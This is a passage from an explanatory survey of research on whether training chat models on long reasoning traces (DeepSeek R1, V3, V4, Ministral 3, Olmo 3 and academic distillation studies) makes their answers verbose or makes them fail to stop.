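DeepSeek asked for traces with short, digestible paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. Above all, it wanted each trace to begin with the user's whole situation, including needs that the request left unstated. The call for brevity again applied to paragraphs, and an instruction to consider the user's situation would, if anything, lengthen the trace as a whole.

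In the printed example, the user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace takes about 290 words to cover the theme, the mood, the rhyme scheme, the twist and the contents of each stanza. The poem has eight lines and about 55 words, so the trace is roughly five times as long. The whole sample is about 460 tokens, well below the general average of 1,420.

Some of this planning is useful. DeepSeek says the added traces helped the model interpret requests by drawing attention to format constraints and the user's intentions. The poem has a fixed ending to work towards, so a little planning makes sense there. DeepSeek doesn't quantify the benefit, though, or compare these traces with shorter ones.

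These samples also make it harder to show that length spreads from maths to chat. If R1 writes 300 words of reasoning before a poem, it may be following training examples of that behaviour, and so may a student model trained on this data. An experiment showing that maths traces alone lengthen chat would have to leave out the traces written for general prompts.

DeepSeek provided no trace for simpler queries, such as "hello". This rule is sensible and, unlike the readability filter, relates the amount of thinking to the prompt. But DeepSeek doesn't say where it drew the line between "hello" and a request for a poem, or how many general samples had no trace. A question about the capital of France could fall on either side. The rule also doesn't specify how long a trace should be when a simple question gets one.

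### Lengths in the finished R1

DeepSeek found that R1 writes more on harder problems. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, its traces averaged 8,793 tokens. They were under 7,000 on the problems it solved most reliably and over 18,000 on the hardest. Much of this length seems useful, since R1 solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o, a conventional model that averaged 711 tokens, solved 24.7%.

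However, even the easiest competition problem is much harder than most questions people ask in chat. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model still overthinks simpler questions and could use tokens more efficiently. So neither the short sums nor the rule for "hello" had solved the problem by the end of training.

The January 2025 version also gives average lengths for R1's final answers on two benchmarks of open-ended requests: 689 tokens (about 500 words) on ArenaHard and 2,218 characters on AlpacaEval 2.0. DeepSeek called these answers concise but gave no figures for another model on the same prompts. The matching passage in the Nature supplement omits the lengths. Both figures come from the finished model, after a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful final answers, so they don't show how long the answers were right after fine-tuning.

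### The six distilled models

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to train its six distilled models. It describes the samples as generated with DeepSeek-R1, but the reasoning traces came from the checkpoint after the first round of reinforcement learning. The traces therefore don't reflect any change the second round made to the length of R1's outputs.

DeepSeek fine-tuned all six students for two or three passes through the data, with a context of 32,768 tokens and 64 samples per batch. It used higher learning rates for smaller students, from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 70-billion-parameter model to $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

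The starting models differed more. The two smallest students began as Qwen models specialised in maths, and three others as general base models. The largest began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and chat, so its answers had a typical length before DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek trained all six students on the same data and didn't train any on a shorter version or on the final answers alone. The students also differed in size, starting model and learning rate, so comparing the lengths of their answers can't show the effect of longer or shorter training data.

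## What developers found when they trained chat models on long traces

While building chat models, a few developers have come close to comparing training with long traces to training without them, which can't be done with R1's distilled students. They work with the data and checkpoints behind released models, at a scale outsiders can rarely match. But they mostly publish the experiments that explain a decision they made. They usually report accuracy scores for these, and often describe length only with a word like "succinct" or "verbose".

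### DeepSeek-V3 and the expert models

DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that later wrote the concise answers in R1's dataset, had learned from an early internal version of R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* came out in December 2024, a month before R1's release. DeepSeek wanted V3 to gain R1's accuracy in maths, code and logic, but found that R1's responses suffered from "overthinking, poor formatting, and excessive length".

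DeepSeek therefore didn't train V3 on R1's responses directly. It built an expert model for each domain and used the experts to write V3's training data:

1. It fine-tuned the expert on two versions of each problem. One paired the problem with an ordinary response. The other paired it with R1's response and added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) asking for reflection and verification.
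2. It then trained the expert by reinforcement learning. Over hundreds of steps, the expert learned to combine R1's habits with the ordinary style, even without the system prompt.
3. Finally, it sampled responses from the expert, kept the good ones by rejection sampling, and fine-tuned V3 on them.

The system prompt indicates which of the two styles the expert model should use. Without it, a model trained on the same problem with both a short response and a very long one would learn to produce either, because nothing in the input would distinguish the two cases. The developers then use reinforcement learning to weaken this separation, so that some of R1's checking appears in ordinary responses.

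For the creative writing, role-play and simple questions in V3's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek used responses from its previous chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5. So if fine-tuning on R1's long responses made V3's everyday replies longer, the effect must have come from the maths, code and logic data.

To test the expert data, DeepSeek trained one version of V2.5 on short reasoning and another on data from the experts. It then compared the two on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

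| Benchmark | Training data | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Short reasoning | 74.6% | 769 |
| MATH-500 | From the experts | 83.2% | 1,510 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short reasoning | 31.1% | 718 |
| LiveCodeBench | From the experts | 37.4% | 783 |

The maths responses nearly doubled in length, while the coding responses grew by only 9%. Across the benchmark, the model used about 8,600 extra tokens for each additional maths problem it solved and about 1,000 for each additional coding problem. Perhaps the coding responses grew less because much of a coding response is the program, whose length largely depends on the task. The expert data affected length very differently in two domains that it covered directly, so it would be risky to guess its effect on chat from either.

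Much of the extra length in maths may have been useful, since accuracy rose by 8.6 points. Measuring the waste would require knowing how much longer responses became on problems the model could already solve, but the averages combine all problems.

The experiment also has no version trained on R1's raw responses, so it can't show how much the expert models shortened them. The average of 1,510 tokens is far below the 6,094 for maths samples in R1's own dataset, but those samples answer different and probably harder problems.

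DeepSeek reported response lengths only for maths and code, and the most important omission is chat. Its results for V3 on open-ended requests are win rates against another model's answers, which don't measure length. DeepSeek acknowledges that learning from R1 substantially increased the average response length in the V2.5 experiment, and says it chose V3's settings to balance accuracy against the computation required. Those settings could have made V3's chat replies longer or had no effect on them.

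### Ministral 3 and the monologue in the answer

An experiment by the French company Mistral AI bears more directly on the style of chat models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral released each size in an Instruct version for chat and a separate Reasoning version. To see whether it could get the Instruct models to reason at greater length, the team added varying proportions of long traces, paired with system prompts, to their fine-tuning data.

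Training on a larger share of long traces improved scores on science and maths benchmarks. It also led to excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking, which the team considered undesirable and unnatural in a general-purpose chat model.

The experiment is good evidence that the traces caused the behaviour, because the team varied their share within one training recipe. It's much weaker evidence about the size of the problem, because the team gives no proportions, scores or response lengths. The monologue might have appeared when long traces made up 5% of the data or only at 50%, and in a few responses or in most of them.

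The team does print an example. The question asks for the sum of all bases $b$ greater than 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base $b$, these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since

$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56,$$

Since $b + 7$ must divide 56, $b$ is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70. The Instruct model also reaches 70, but it starts with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step", repeats the question and explains how number bases work. It breaks off twice with "Wait", the second time to set up the same condition another way. It then writes that it thinks it has finished, goes over the key step again, and gives the sum twice.

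The Instruct model writes no separate trace, so the user sees all of this self-questioning. However, the prompt is a competition maths problem, the kind of question long traces usually cover, and the team had set out to make the model reason for longer. The example doesn't show that the model would second-guess itself in a reply about a recipe or an email. The team may also have seen second-guessing in everyday replies like these, or it may not have wanted chat users to get this style even on maths.

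Mistral, like DeepSeek, attached system prompts to its long responses, presumably so that the model would associate the reflective style with the instruction. Mistral's account doesn't make clear whether the monologue appeared only when the prompt was present. If it did, the model was following instructions, and developers could avoid the problem by leaving the prompt out. If the monologue also appeared without the prompt, the attempt to keep the reflective style separate from ordinary chat had failed, and other developers who mix traces with chat data should worry about the same problem.

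The team also compares its models' verbosity with that of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models by plotting output tokens against accuracy on a subset of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. It notes that Qwen 3 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems before its general reinforcement learning, while Ministral 3 Instruct did not, and thinks this likely explains the difference in verbosity. If so, the cause would be reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning on traces. But the comparison is poor evidence for any single cause, because the two families also differ in their pre-training data, their teachers and much else. The GPQA results also may not apply to everyday chat.

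### The 3-billion-parameter model that couldn't stop

Mistral fine-tuned its smallest Reasoning model on a mixture of short and long reasoning from many domains, including general dialogue. The resulting model was brittle and overly verbose, with a lot of repetition and some responses that never ended.

The repetition more likely comes from the model's small size than from its training data, because the team had already removed traces with excessive repetition. A small model can lose track partway through a long trace and get stuck in a loop, which makes its outputs longer than any of its training examples. The team reports this problem only for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose base version was also more sensitive to training settings than the larger ones.

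To fix it, the team used logit distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $q$ is the teacher's probability for each token and $p_\theta$ is the student's. Ordinary fine-tuning is the special case in which $q$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all the others.

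Suppose that after finishing a solution, the teacher would stop with probability 0.7 and write "Wait" with probability 0.3. If the sampled trace continues with "Wait", ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student towards "Wait" at that point, while logit distillation pushes it mainly towards stopping. With enough sampled traces, ordinary fine-tuning would also approach the teacher's probabilities, but a student rarely sees many continuations of the same long trace.

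The teacher was Magistral Small 1.2, another of Mistral's reasoning models. Logit distillation reduced the verbosity and made the later reinforcement learning more stable. So a student's output length can depend on how it learns from its examples as well as on their length. Mistral doesn't separate the effect of training on the teacher's probabilities from the effect of this particular teacher, and it gives no token counts before or after the change.

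Both versions of Ministral 3 then went through preference training, in which the model writes two responses and a reward model ranks them. If a response loops endlessly, Mistral automatically counts it as the worse one. Mistral removed the traces from the Reasoning models' responses before ranking, so the reward model compared only the final answers. The team had noticed that its reasoning models lagged in general conversation. Preference training considerably improved the two larger ones on chat benchmarks. The smallest didn't improve much on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations. These results measure the quality of the conversation, not its length.

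### Olmo 3, a chat model that started as a reasoning model

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family includes Think, a reasoning model, and Instruct, a chat model that answers without a reasoning trace. The team built Instruct from a Think checkpoint that had already had supervised fine-tuning on long traces, rather than from the base model.

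The team then fine-tuned this checkpoint on about 2.15 million prompts with direct responses. They removed any traces from the source datasets, along with the special tokens that marked them.

To test the earlier stage of training on traces, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with and without it. With it, the average score over ten benchmarks rose from 44.5 to 47.8. Scores rose from 60.3 to 65.9 on MATH and from 29.7 to 34.4 on GPQA, but barely changed on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests (27.0 to 27.1). The team reports that the average response length was "minimally affected" and that the answers were succinct, with no remnants of thinking traces.

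The traces had taught the Think model to write at length. The team notes that Think's responses were already extremely long when reinforcement learning began. They got slightly shorter, then grew only slowly, probably because the earlier training had already taught the model to write traces of up to 32,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on direct responses seems to have stopped Instruct from writing at such length while keeping some of the gain in ability.

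The Olmo result doesn't necessarily conflict with Mistral's. Mistral mixed long traces into the chat model's fine-tuning data, so the model learned both styles at once. The Olmo team trained on the traces first, and its last 2 million examples were all direct responses without a trace. Training in that order is quite plausibly safer than mixing the two. A developer with only a few thousand direct responses might have seen more of the verbosity remain, but the Olmo team didn't test smaller amounts.

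The claim about length is less well documented than the claim about accuracy. The team gives scores for each benchmark but no token counts to support its statement that length was "minimally affected", and an average could hide longer responses on some kinds of prompt. The team observes elsewhere that scores on MATH and AIME rise with response length, so the model may have written somewhat more on maths. The flat AlpacaEval score doesn't rule out longer chat replies either, because the team uses a version that adjusts for length. Still, the team was looking for wordiness in this model and would probably have noticed if its answers had started to contain traces.

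The team did find wordiness, but attributed it to preference data, in which the model learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The chosen responses tended to be longer. In a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs where the team had simply preferred a large model's response to a small model's, the gap was at least 564 tokens. The team found that models often learn this length bias along with the intended difference in quality, and then write significantly more per prompt.

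To prevent this, the team limited the length difference within its chat and multi-turn pairs to 100 tokens. The model became much more concise and did worse on maths benchmarks, but staff who tried it almost always preferred the shorter answers. The concise 7-billion-parameter model also performed better after reinforcement learning. The team guesses that a model that uses fewer tokens can make better use of a fixed limit, in this case 8,000 tokens per response.

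The Olmo team found that a chat model first trained on long traces could stay concise, and that preference data could make it verbose. This supports the rival explanation for long final answers. The released Instruct model is weaker evidence than these intermediate results, because the team also considered response length when choosing checkpoints. The team has released its fine-tuning data, so another group could repeat the comparison and count tokens on ordinary chat prompts.

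### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, two months after releasing R1. The update's model card lists improvements to Chinese writing, including alignment with R1's writing style and better medium-to-long-form writing. It also lists more detailed outputs when users ask for reports based on web searches.

So at least some of the resemblance between DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models was deliberate. People who found the updated V3 wordier than its predecessor may have been noticing an intended change rather than a side effect of training on traces. R1's style could have reached V3 through traces, R1's final answers or preference training, and DeepSeek didn't specify in the model card which it used.

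Traces then became shorter. DeepSeek-V3.1, released later in 2025, could respond with or without thinking. In *DeepSeek 3.1*, the software developer Simon Willison passes on Drew Breunig's observation that, in DeepSeek's results on maths, science and coding benchmarks, V3.1's thinking mode matched the scores of an updated R1 with 25–50% fewer tokens. A company can evidently make its reasoning model use fewer tokens without losing accuracy on such tasks, but this does not directly concern the length of chat replies.

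For its next model, DeepSeek used different models to write the long traces and the direct responses in the training data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialists for domains such as maths, programming and search, which generated data for the final model. Using separate models should reduce the risk that a direct response is a trace without its tags, but DeepSeek doesn't report testing this by training a version on direct responses from the thinking models.

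DeepSeek also included a length penalty in V3.2's reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks. It weakened the penalty for Speciale, an experimental variant trained only on reasoning data to explore longer thinking. The length of V3.2's outputs therefore depends on the penalty DeepSeek chose as well as on the length of the specialists' responses.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and changes how the final model learns from its teachers. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of specialist teachers, of which there are more than ten. The loss is

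$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher number $i$, and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, on text that the student wrote.

This may matter for length because a student trained only on finished traces gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, such as how to stop once it starts rambling. Under V4's method, if the student rambles during training where the teacher would have stopped, training pushes it towards stopping. The student could still become verbose if the teacher is verbose. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for each of V4's three levels of reasoning effort, one of which doesn't use thinking, and gave each level its own length penalty and context window.

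DeepSeek also describes how response length can change by accident. Its computing cluster sometimes interrupts a response. If the system restarted interrupted responses from scratch, short ones would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as the model writes it and resuming from there. Few developers report such details, so readers can't assume that training data explains a difference in output length between two companies' models.

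The V4 team's closest test of visible wordiness is a human evaluation that compared V4's larger version, at maximum effort, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks. The team praises V4 for often adding supplementary insights and self-verification steps, and for writing in-depth prose where Claude used simple bullet points. It also admits that V4 is less good at condensing long texts into succinct summaries. Someone who wanted a quick answer might complain about all of these traits. But the maximum-effort setting includes a system prompt with instructions to be very thorough and write out the entire deliberation, so V4's wordiness may come from that prompt instead of its training.

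## Experiments on whether students copy the length of their training traces

Academic groups work with much smaller models than developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral do, but they can train several copies of a model on traces that differ in a known way and count the tokens each copy writes. In most of these experiments, students trained on longer traces wrote more. But a higher average can come from students copying the length of their training data or from students failing to stop.

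### Copied length and failure to stop

A student has copied the length of its data if it writes solutions about as long as the training traces and then ends them. A student that fails to stop has picked up the style of a long trace without learning where to finish, so it keeps writing until it reaches the researchers' token limit. If $c$ is the share of responses that end by themselves, $\bar l_{\text{end}}$ their average length and $L$ the limit, the overall average is

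$$\bar l = c\,\bar l_{\text{end}} + (1-c)\,L$$

Suppose a student trains on traces of 4,000 tokens, then ends 90% of its responses at exactly that length and runs to a limit of 32,768 tokens on the rest. Its responses would average about 6,900 tokens, 72% more than the traces, even though every response it finished was the same length as the traces. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average would be about 4,400.

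So averages from two laboratories with different limits aren't comparable unless nearly all the responses finished. The difference also matters to users, because a response that copies the length of a long trace is slow but reaches an answer, while one that never ends may not.

### Changing the traces and keeping the problems

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, ran the cleanest test of copying. They had two teacher models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solve problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and kept one correct solution per problem, about 6,700 per teacher. They then shortened each solution by repeatedly deleting the token whose removal least reduced the probability of the remaining text and the answer. The students were Llama 2 and Mistral, older chat models with 7 billion parameters.

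On GSM8K validation problems, a student trained on the full solutions averaged 189 tokens. Students trained on solutions pruned to 90%, 80% and 70% of their length averaged 161, 148 and 134 tokens. Reductions in exact proportion would have given 170, 151 and 132, so the students followed the length of their training data closely. They also left out articles and punctuation, as the pruned solutions did.

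Responses that failed to stop are very unlikely to have affected the result. If even 1% of responses had run to a limit of 4,096 tokens, the average would have risen by about 40 tokens, more than the gap between any two neighbouring settings. But these were ordinary worked solutions of a few hundred tokens at most, without the reflection and restarts of an R1 trace, and the test problems came from the same set as the training problems.

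Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, worked with much longer traces. They made teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model, $\theta_R$, with those of a short-answer model, $\theta_I$:

$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher is the reasoning model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the short-answer model. The team used six values of $\lambda$ for each of three pairs of Qwen or Llama models. All the teachers attempted the same 4,000 MATH training problems. The team kept only the problems that every blend in a pair solved correctly and completely, which left between 1,015 and 2,261 per pair. The short-answer model therefore solved every problem in the data, so none of them needed a long solution.

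Kim and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in each of three instruction-tuned students, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B. They tested the students on 200 problems from MATH-500, counting tokens, reflective markers such as "wait", and responses that hit the generation limit. In all nine combinations of teacher pair and student, the markers in the student's responses closely tracked those in its teacher's, and responses became shorter as the markers decreased.

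The students clearly learned something from the longer traces, but it's hard to say whether they learned to write at length or to keep second-guessing themselves, because the two habits changed together in the teachers. In one pair, a small change in the blend halved the length of the training solutions and cut the teacher's reflective markers by two thirds, though the teacher still wrote its reasoning between think tags.

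Failure to stop was probably a large part of the problem. Students became more accurate as their teachers' solutions got shorter, mostly because fewer responses hit the limit. In eight of the nine combinations, accuracy among finished responses fell as the solutions got shorter, but the students trained on the longest traces finished fewer problems, and easier ones. Every training solution was complete, so the students can't have learned to run on from truncated examples.

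### Students that write different amounts after the same traces

Students trained on the same traces can write different amounts, which suggests that they don't only copy length. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the response lengths of two of DeepSeek's distilled models on MATH-500. The 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 5,870 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 4,078. Both were Qwen maths models trained on the same data, though at different learning rates. The smaller student made more mistakes, and wrong responses tend to be longer, which accounts for some of the gap.

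The number of traces matters too. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on correct R1 traces from a public maths dataset. They made six training sets, ranging from 8,000 to 220,000 traces, with one trace per problem. They measured accuracy on three maths benchmarks and average response length on MATH-500, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

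After training on 8,000 traces, the models generally wrote much longer responses and got fewer answers right. Even Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 50% to 45%, and Gemma 3 1B's fell to about a quarter of its original level. As the training sets grew, accuracy recovered and responses became shorter. After 32,000 traces, Qwen2.5-14B scored 66% with about 4,000 tokens per response, and the 7B Qwen model scored 53% with about 5,000.

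The smallest models recovered only partly. Qwen2.5-0.5B started at 14%, dropped a lot after training on 8,000 to 16,000 traces as its responses got much longer, and was still at 11% after 220,000. Gemma 3 1B went from 24% to 15%.

All six training sets came from the same source, so their traces presumably had similar average lengths. If so, responses must have become shorter with more training because the students had learned the traces better. Luo and colleagues suspect that students first imitate the surface of long reasoning, which makes them verbose, and only later learn its structure.

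Some of the early damage may come from small, noisy training batches instead of a shortage of traces. Luo and colleagues increased the batch size from 8 to 128 as the data grew but kept the learning rate the same, and every model made between 3,000 and 4,000 updates. The students with the least data therefore also learned from the smallest and noisiest batches.

There is good evidence that students pick up the surface style early. In the Qwen models, the share of MATH-500 responses containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 traces. In the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without. Harder problems probably lead to both reflection and longer working, so reflection may not account for the whole difference.

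Luo and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy by accumulated errors. A longer response has more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest version of this argument, each step fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and the model never corrects a mistake, so a response with $k$ steps is right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, a ten-step response is right 90% of the time and a sixty-step response 55% of the time.

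The explanation was also tested with 400 generated arithmetic expressions of 5 to 15 operations, which don't require interpreting a word problem. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's average response grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy fell by 30%. Both recovered gradually with more data.

One printed response shows how this can happen. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B correctly evaluates an expression as 11,440. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, it adds 59 to 11,250 and gets 11,299 instead of 11,309. It rechecks its work several times, repeats the mistake, and settles on 11,430 after more than 5,000 tokens. The version trained on 64,000 traces also checks its work many times but reaches 11,440.

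That last response doesn't fit the simple formula well, because the formula predicts that a long response should be less reliable even when its extra steps are checks. Checking apparently helps a model only if the model can do it competently, and otherwise wastes tokens. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from students failing to stop, because a response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer. Luo and colleagues' averages don't separate these responses from finished ones, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that unfinished responses could be common in students this small.

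### Responses that never end

Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures directly, using two public sets of reasoning traces for the same 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking generated the traces in s1K, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the much longer ones in s1K-1.1. The students were Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, and the test was again MATH-500. They used GPT-4o-mini to find responses that repeated identical sentences many times, then calculated the share of wrong answers that had this repetition.

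This repeat rate was higher for students of the longer traces and for smaller students. It exceeded 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1's traces. If that student got about as many problems wrong as the same-sized student of Gemini's traces (57%), then roughly a third of all its responses got stuck in repetition. In one response, it wrote "wait" 577 times and a single paragraph 180 times, and reached the maximum length without giving an answer.

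The comparison doesn't isolate length, because R1's traces were also higher quality. On balance, R1's traces seem to have helped, at least in the larger students. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 63.0% with R1's traces and 57.9% with Gemini's, while the 32-billion-parameter student scored 89.6% with R1's and 87.0% with Gemini's. Long traces can therefore raise a student's accuracy even if they make its failures more repetitive.

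The students were sometimes close to stopping. At the ends of repeated blocks, the end marker was among the five most probable next tokens in 87.5% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues made the marker more probable, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on s1 traces went from 4,843 tokens per response to 1,984 with no loss of accuracy.

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, should in principle help such students learn to stop, because it trains them on their own responses, guided by the teacher's probabilities. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests this on maths with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3 students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters.

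Before distillation, each student learned to write traces through supervised fine-tuning on either 5,878 short solutions from an outside source or 1,524 of the teacher's own long ones. After the short solutions, the three students closed their traces in 65%, 46% and 61% of responses, from largest to smallest. After the long solutions, their responses filled the 7,168-token training limit from the first step of distillation. Students trained on the long solutions were also less accurate. Across three maths benchmarks, the largest got 33% right per attempt, compared with 53% after the short solutions, and the smallest got 5.5%, compared with 24%. The two sets also differ in size and authorship, so length may not explain all of these differences.

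On-policy distillation made students close their traces less often. Among the students that had started with short solutions, the share of responses with a closed trace fell within ten steps from 62% to 21% for the largest and from 58% to 11% for the smallest. Raising the token limit to 16,384 didn't prevent the drop in the smallest student.

Students that were running on got almost no training signal to stop, because the teacher would have continued too. Along a typical response that ran to the limit, the teacher's probability of closing the trace never rose above about one in ten million. Where a student had closed its trace, the teacher usually gave closing a high probability, with medians from 0.67 to 0.98 across the three students.

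A student could also stop less often because all its responses grew longer and more of them hit the length limit. *Solving Without Stopping* tests this explanation on Qwen's own post-trained 0.6-billion-parameter model. If every response had grown by the same factor, the share of responses that stopped with a correct answer would have fallen from 30.5% to 22.9%. The actual share was 31.1%, and most of the stops with wrong answers disappeared.

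So distillation mostly kept the stops that came with right answers and removed the others, which left a weak student with few stops. After training on the short solutions, the smallest student was right at only 4% of its stops and the largest at 52%. Late in distillation, the smallest closed 2.3% of its traces and the largest 22.6%. All three students still became more accurate, but the smaller two increasingly ran to the limit on problems where they would earlier have stopped with a wrong answer.

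When neither teacher nor student used a separate trace, students of every size still ended their responses. Mistral also reported less verbosity after training its 3-billion-parameter model on a teacher's probabilities, so this kind of training doesn't always make students less likely to stop.

### Teachers whose length varies with difficulty

If a teacher writes briefly on easy questions and at length on hard ones, its student might learn that pattern as well as the average length. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, had AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 answer the same 1.89 million queries, sampling each teacher until its response passed a check. They then trained a copy of the Qwen2.5-32B base model on each set of responses. The table shows the average response length, in tokens, in each training set and for each student on three benchmarks.

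| Teacher | Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 3,757 | 3,496 | 18,199 | 23,427 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,197 | 6,429 | 16,976 | 13,577 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,785 | 3,613 | 13,496 | 30,731 |

AM-Thinking-v1's maths responses varied most in length, with many under 1,024 tokens and many over 10,240. The student trained on them wrote 5.2 times as much on AIME 2025 as on the easier MATH-500, compared with 3.7 times for R1's student and 2.6 times for Qwen3's. Tian and colleagues conclude that the wide range of lengths probably helped the student adapt to a problem's difficulty.

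This is plausible but not well established. A wide range of lengths doesn't show that the short responses were for the easy questions, and Tian and colleagues don't report the teachers' response lengths by difficulty. The advantage over R1's student also comes almost entirely from the hard problems. AM-Thinking-v1's student wrote 35% more on AIME 2025 but only 3% less on MATH-500. Brevity on easy questions matters more for overthinking, but even MATH-500 consists of competition problems.

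The coding results don't fit well with the idea that students copy the length of their training traces. The average length of the training data differed by only 12% between the teachers, yet R1's student wrote more than twice as much on LiveCodeBench as Qwen3's. R1's student also had the lowest score of the three, 57.0%. Its responses averaged 30,731 tokens, close to the 32,000-token limit that Tian and colleagues set for training samples.

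A likely explanation is that some responses failed to stop and ran to the test limit of 49,152 tokens. If the responses that finished averaged 20,000 tokens, about 37% of all responses must have reached the limit to produce the overall average. Tian and colleagues don't report how many responses were unfinished, so the true share could be quite different.

### Evidence from outside maths

Almost all these tests used maths, with a little code, so they are much better evidence about the length of traces than about the length of chat replies. Tian and colleagues could have tested general chat too, since it made up 41.8% of their training samples, but they didn't measure how much their students wrote in chat.

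Kim and colleagues' students did carry their long, reflective style somewhat beyond the training data. The team compared the weight changes in students trained on long solutions and found a set of directions they shared. Removing these directions cut reflective markers on MATH-500 to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous level and left mostly short, complete solutions. It also largely turned off the style on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, so students trained only on maths must have been reasoning that way there too. But these are still exam questions, which are very different from everyday chat requests such as asking for a recipe.

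Adding the same directions at double strength to a student trained on short solutions made it use "wait" and similar markers early in its responses, but the student rarely finished those responses. So a student can take on the style of a long trace without being able to finish one.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Widening The Distillation Bottleneck for Reasoning Models*, give examples closer to everyday use. In one, a distilled model has to translate a polite Chinese greeting into English. It produces a rough translation, rejects it, produces a good one, and then keeps proposing alternatives without giving a final answer. In another, a user wants to tell people that their major is computer science without using the words "computer" or "science", and the model again goes through one idea after another until it reaches its length limit. These examples were chosen for the paper,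 so they don't show how often this happens.

Yin and colleagues also varied trace length. They built reasoning paths with two general-purpose models, inserting prompts for steps such as reflection and double-checking, and picked long, medium or short paths for the same questions. They then used these paths as the preferred responses in preference training and counted ineffective outputs.

Training with long paths did the most harm outside maths. On English instruction-following prompts, 22.4% of outputs were ineffective after training with long paths, compared with 4.0% after training with short ones. On Chinese prompts, the figures were 32.3% and 1.9%. The difference was smaller on MATH (28.4% and 16.2%) and negligible on GSM8K. On AIME, training with short paths gave worse results.

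However, Yin and colleagues found no such effect of length in preliminary experiments with supervised fine-tuning, though they give no figures, and they recommended the longest paths for that stage. Their finding is evidence against the idea that long supervised traces are enough to make a model ramble in chat.

The choice of supervised data could still greatly weaken instruction following. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.2% on English instruction following before any further training. Fine-tuning on Sky-T1, an existing public set of reasoning traces, reduced this to 31.6%, while fine-tuning on Yin and colleagues' own paths left it at 76.6%. Both sets teach step-by-step reasoning, so training on reasoning traces doesn't necessarily harm instruction following. The two sets differ in much more than length, and the scores don't show how many failures were responses that never ended.

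## Experiments that select the longest traces

Public sets of reasoning traces can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, and training on all of them is expensive. Curators who can afford to train on only part of a set often keep the longest traces, a rule that needs no human labels or second model. Student models trained this way tend to do well on hard maths. But the rule also removes short examples from the data, which could plausibly make a student model write long answers to prompts that don't need them.

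### Long answers in early chat training

The rule is older than R1. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied it to three datasets of ordinary requests and answers, with no traces. Shen fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the examples with the longest answers, then had GPT-4 compare its replies with those of models trained on other selections. With $W$ wins and $L$ losses in $N$ comparisons, the score was

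$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{W - L}{N}$$

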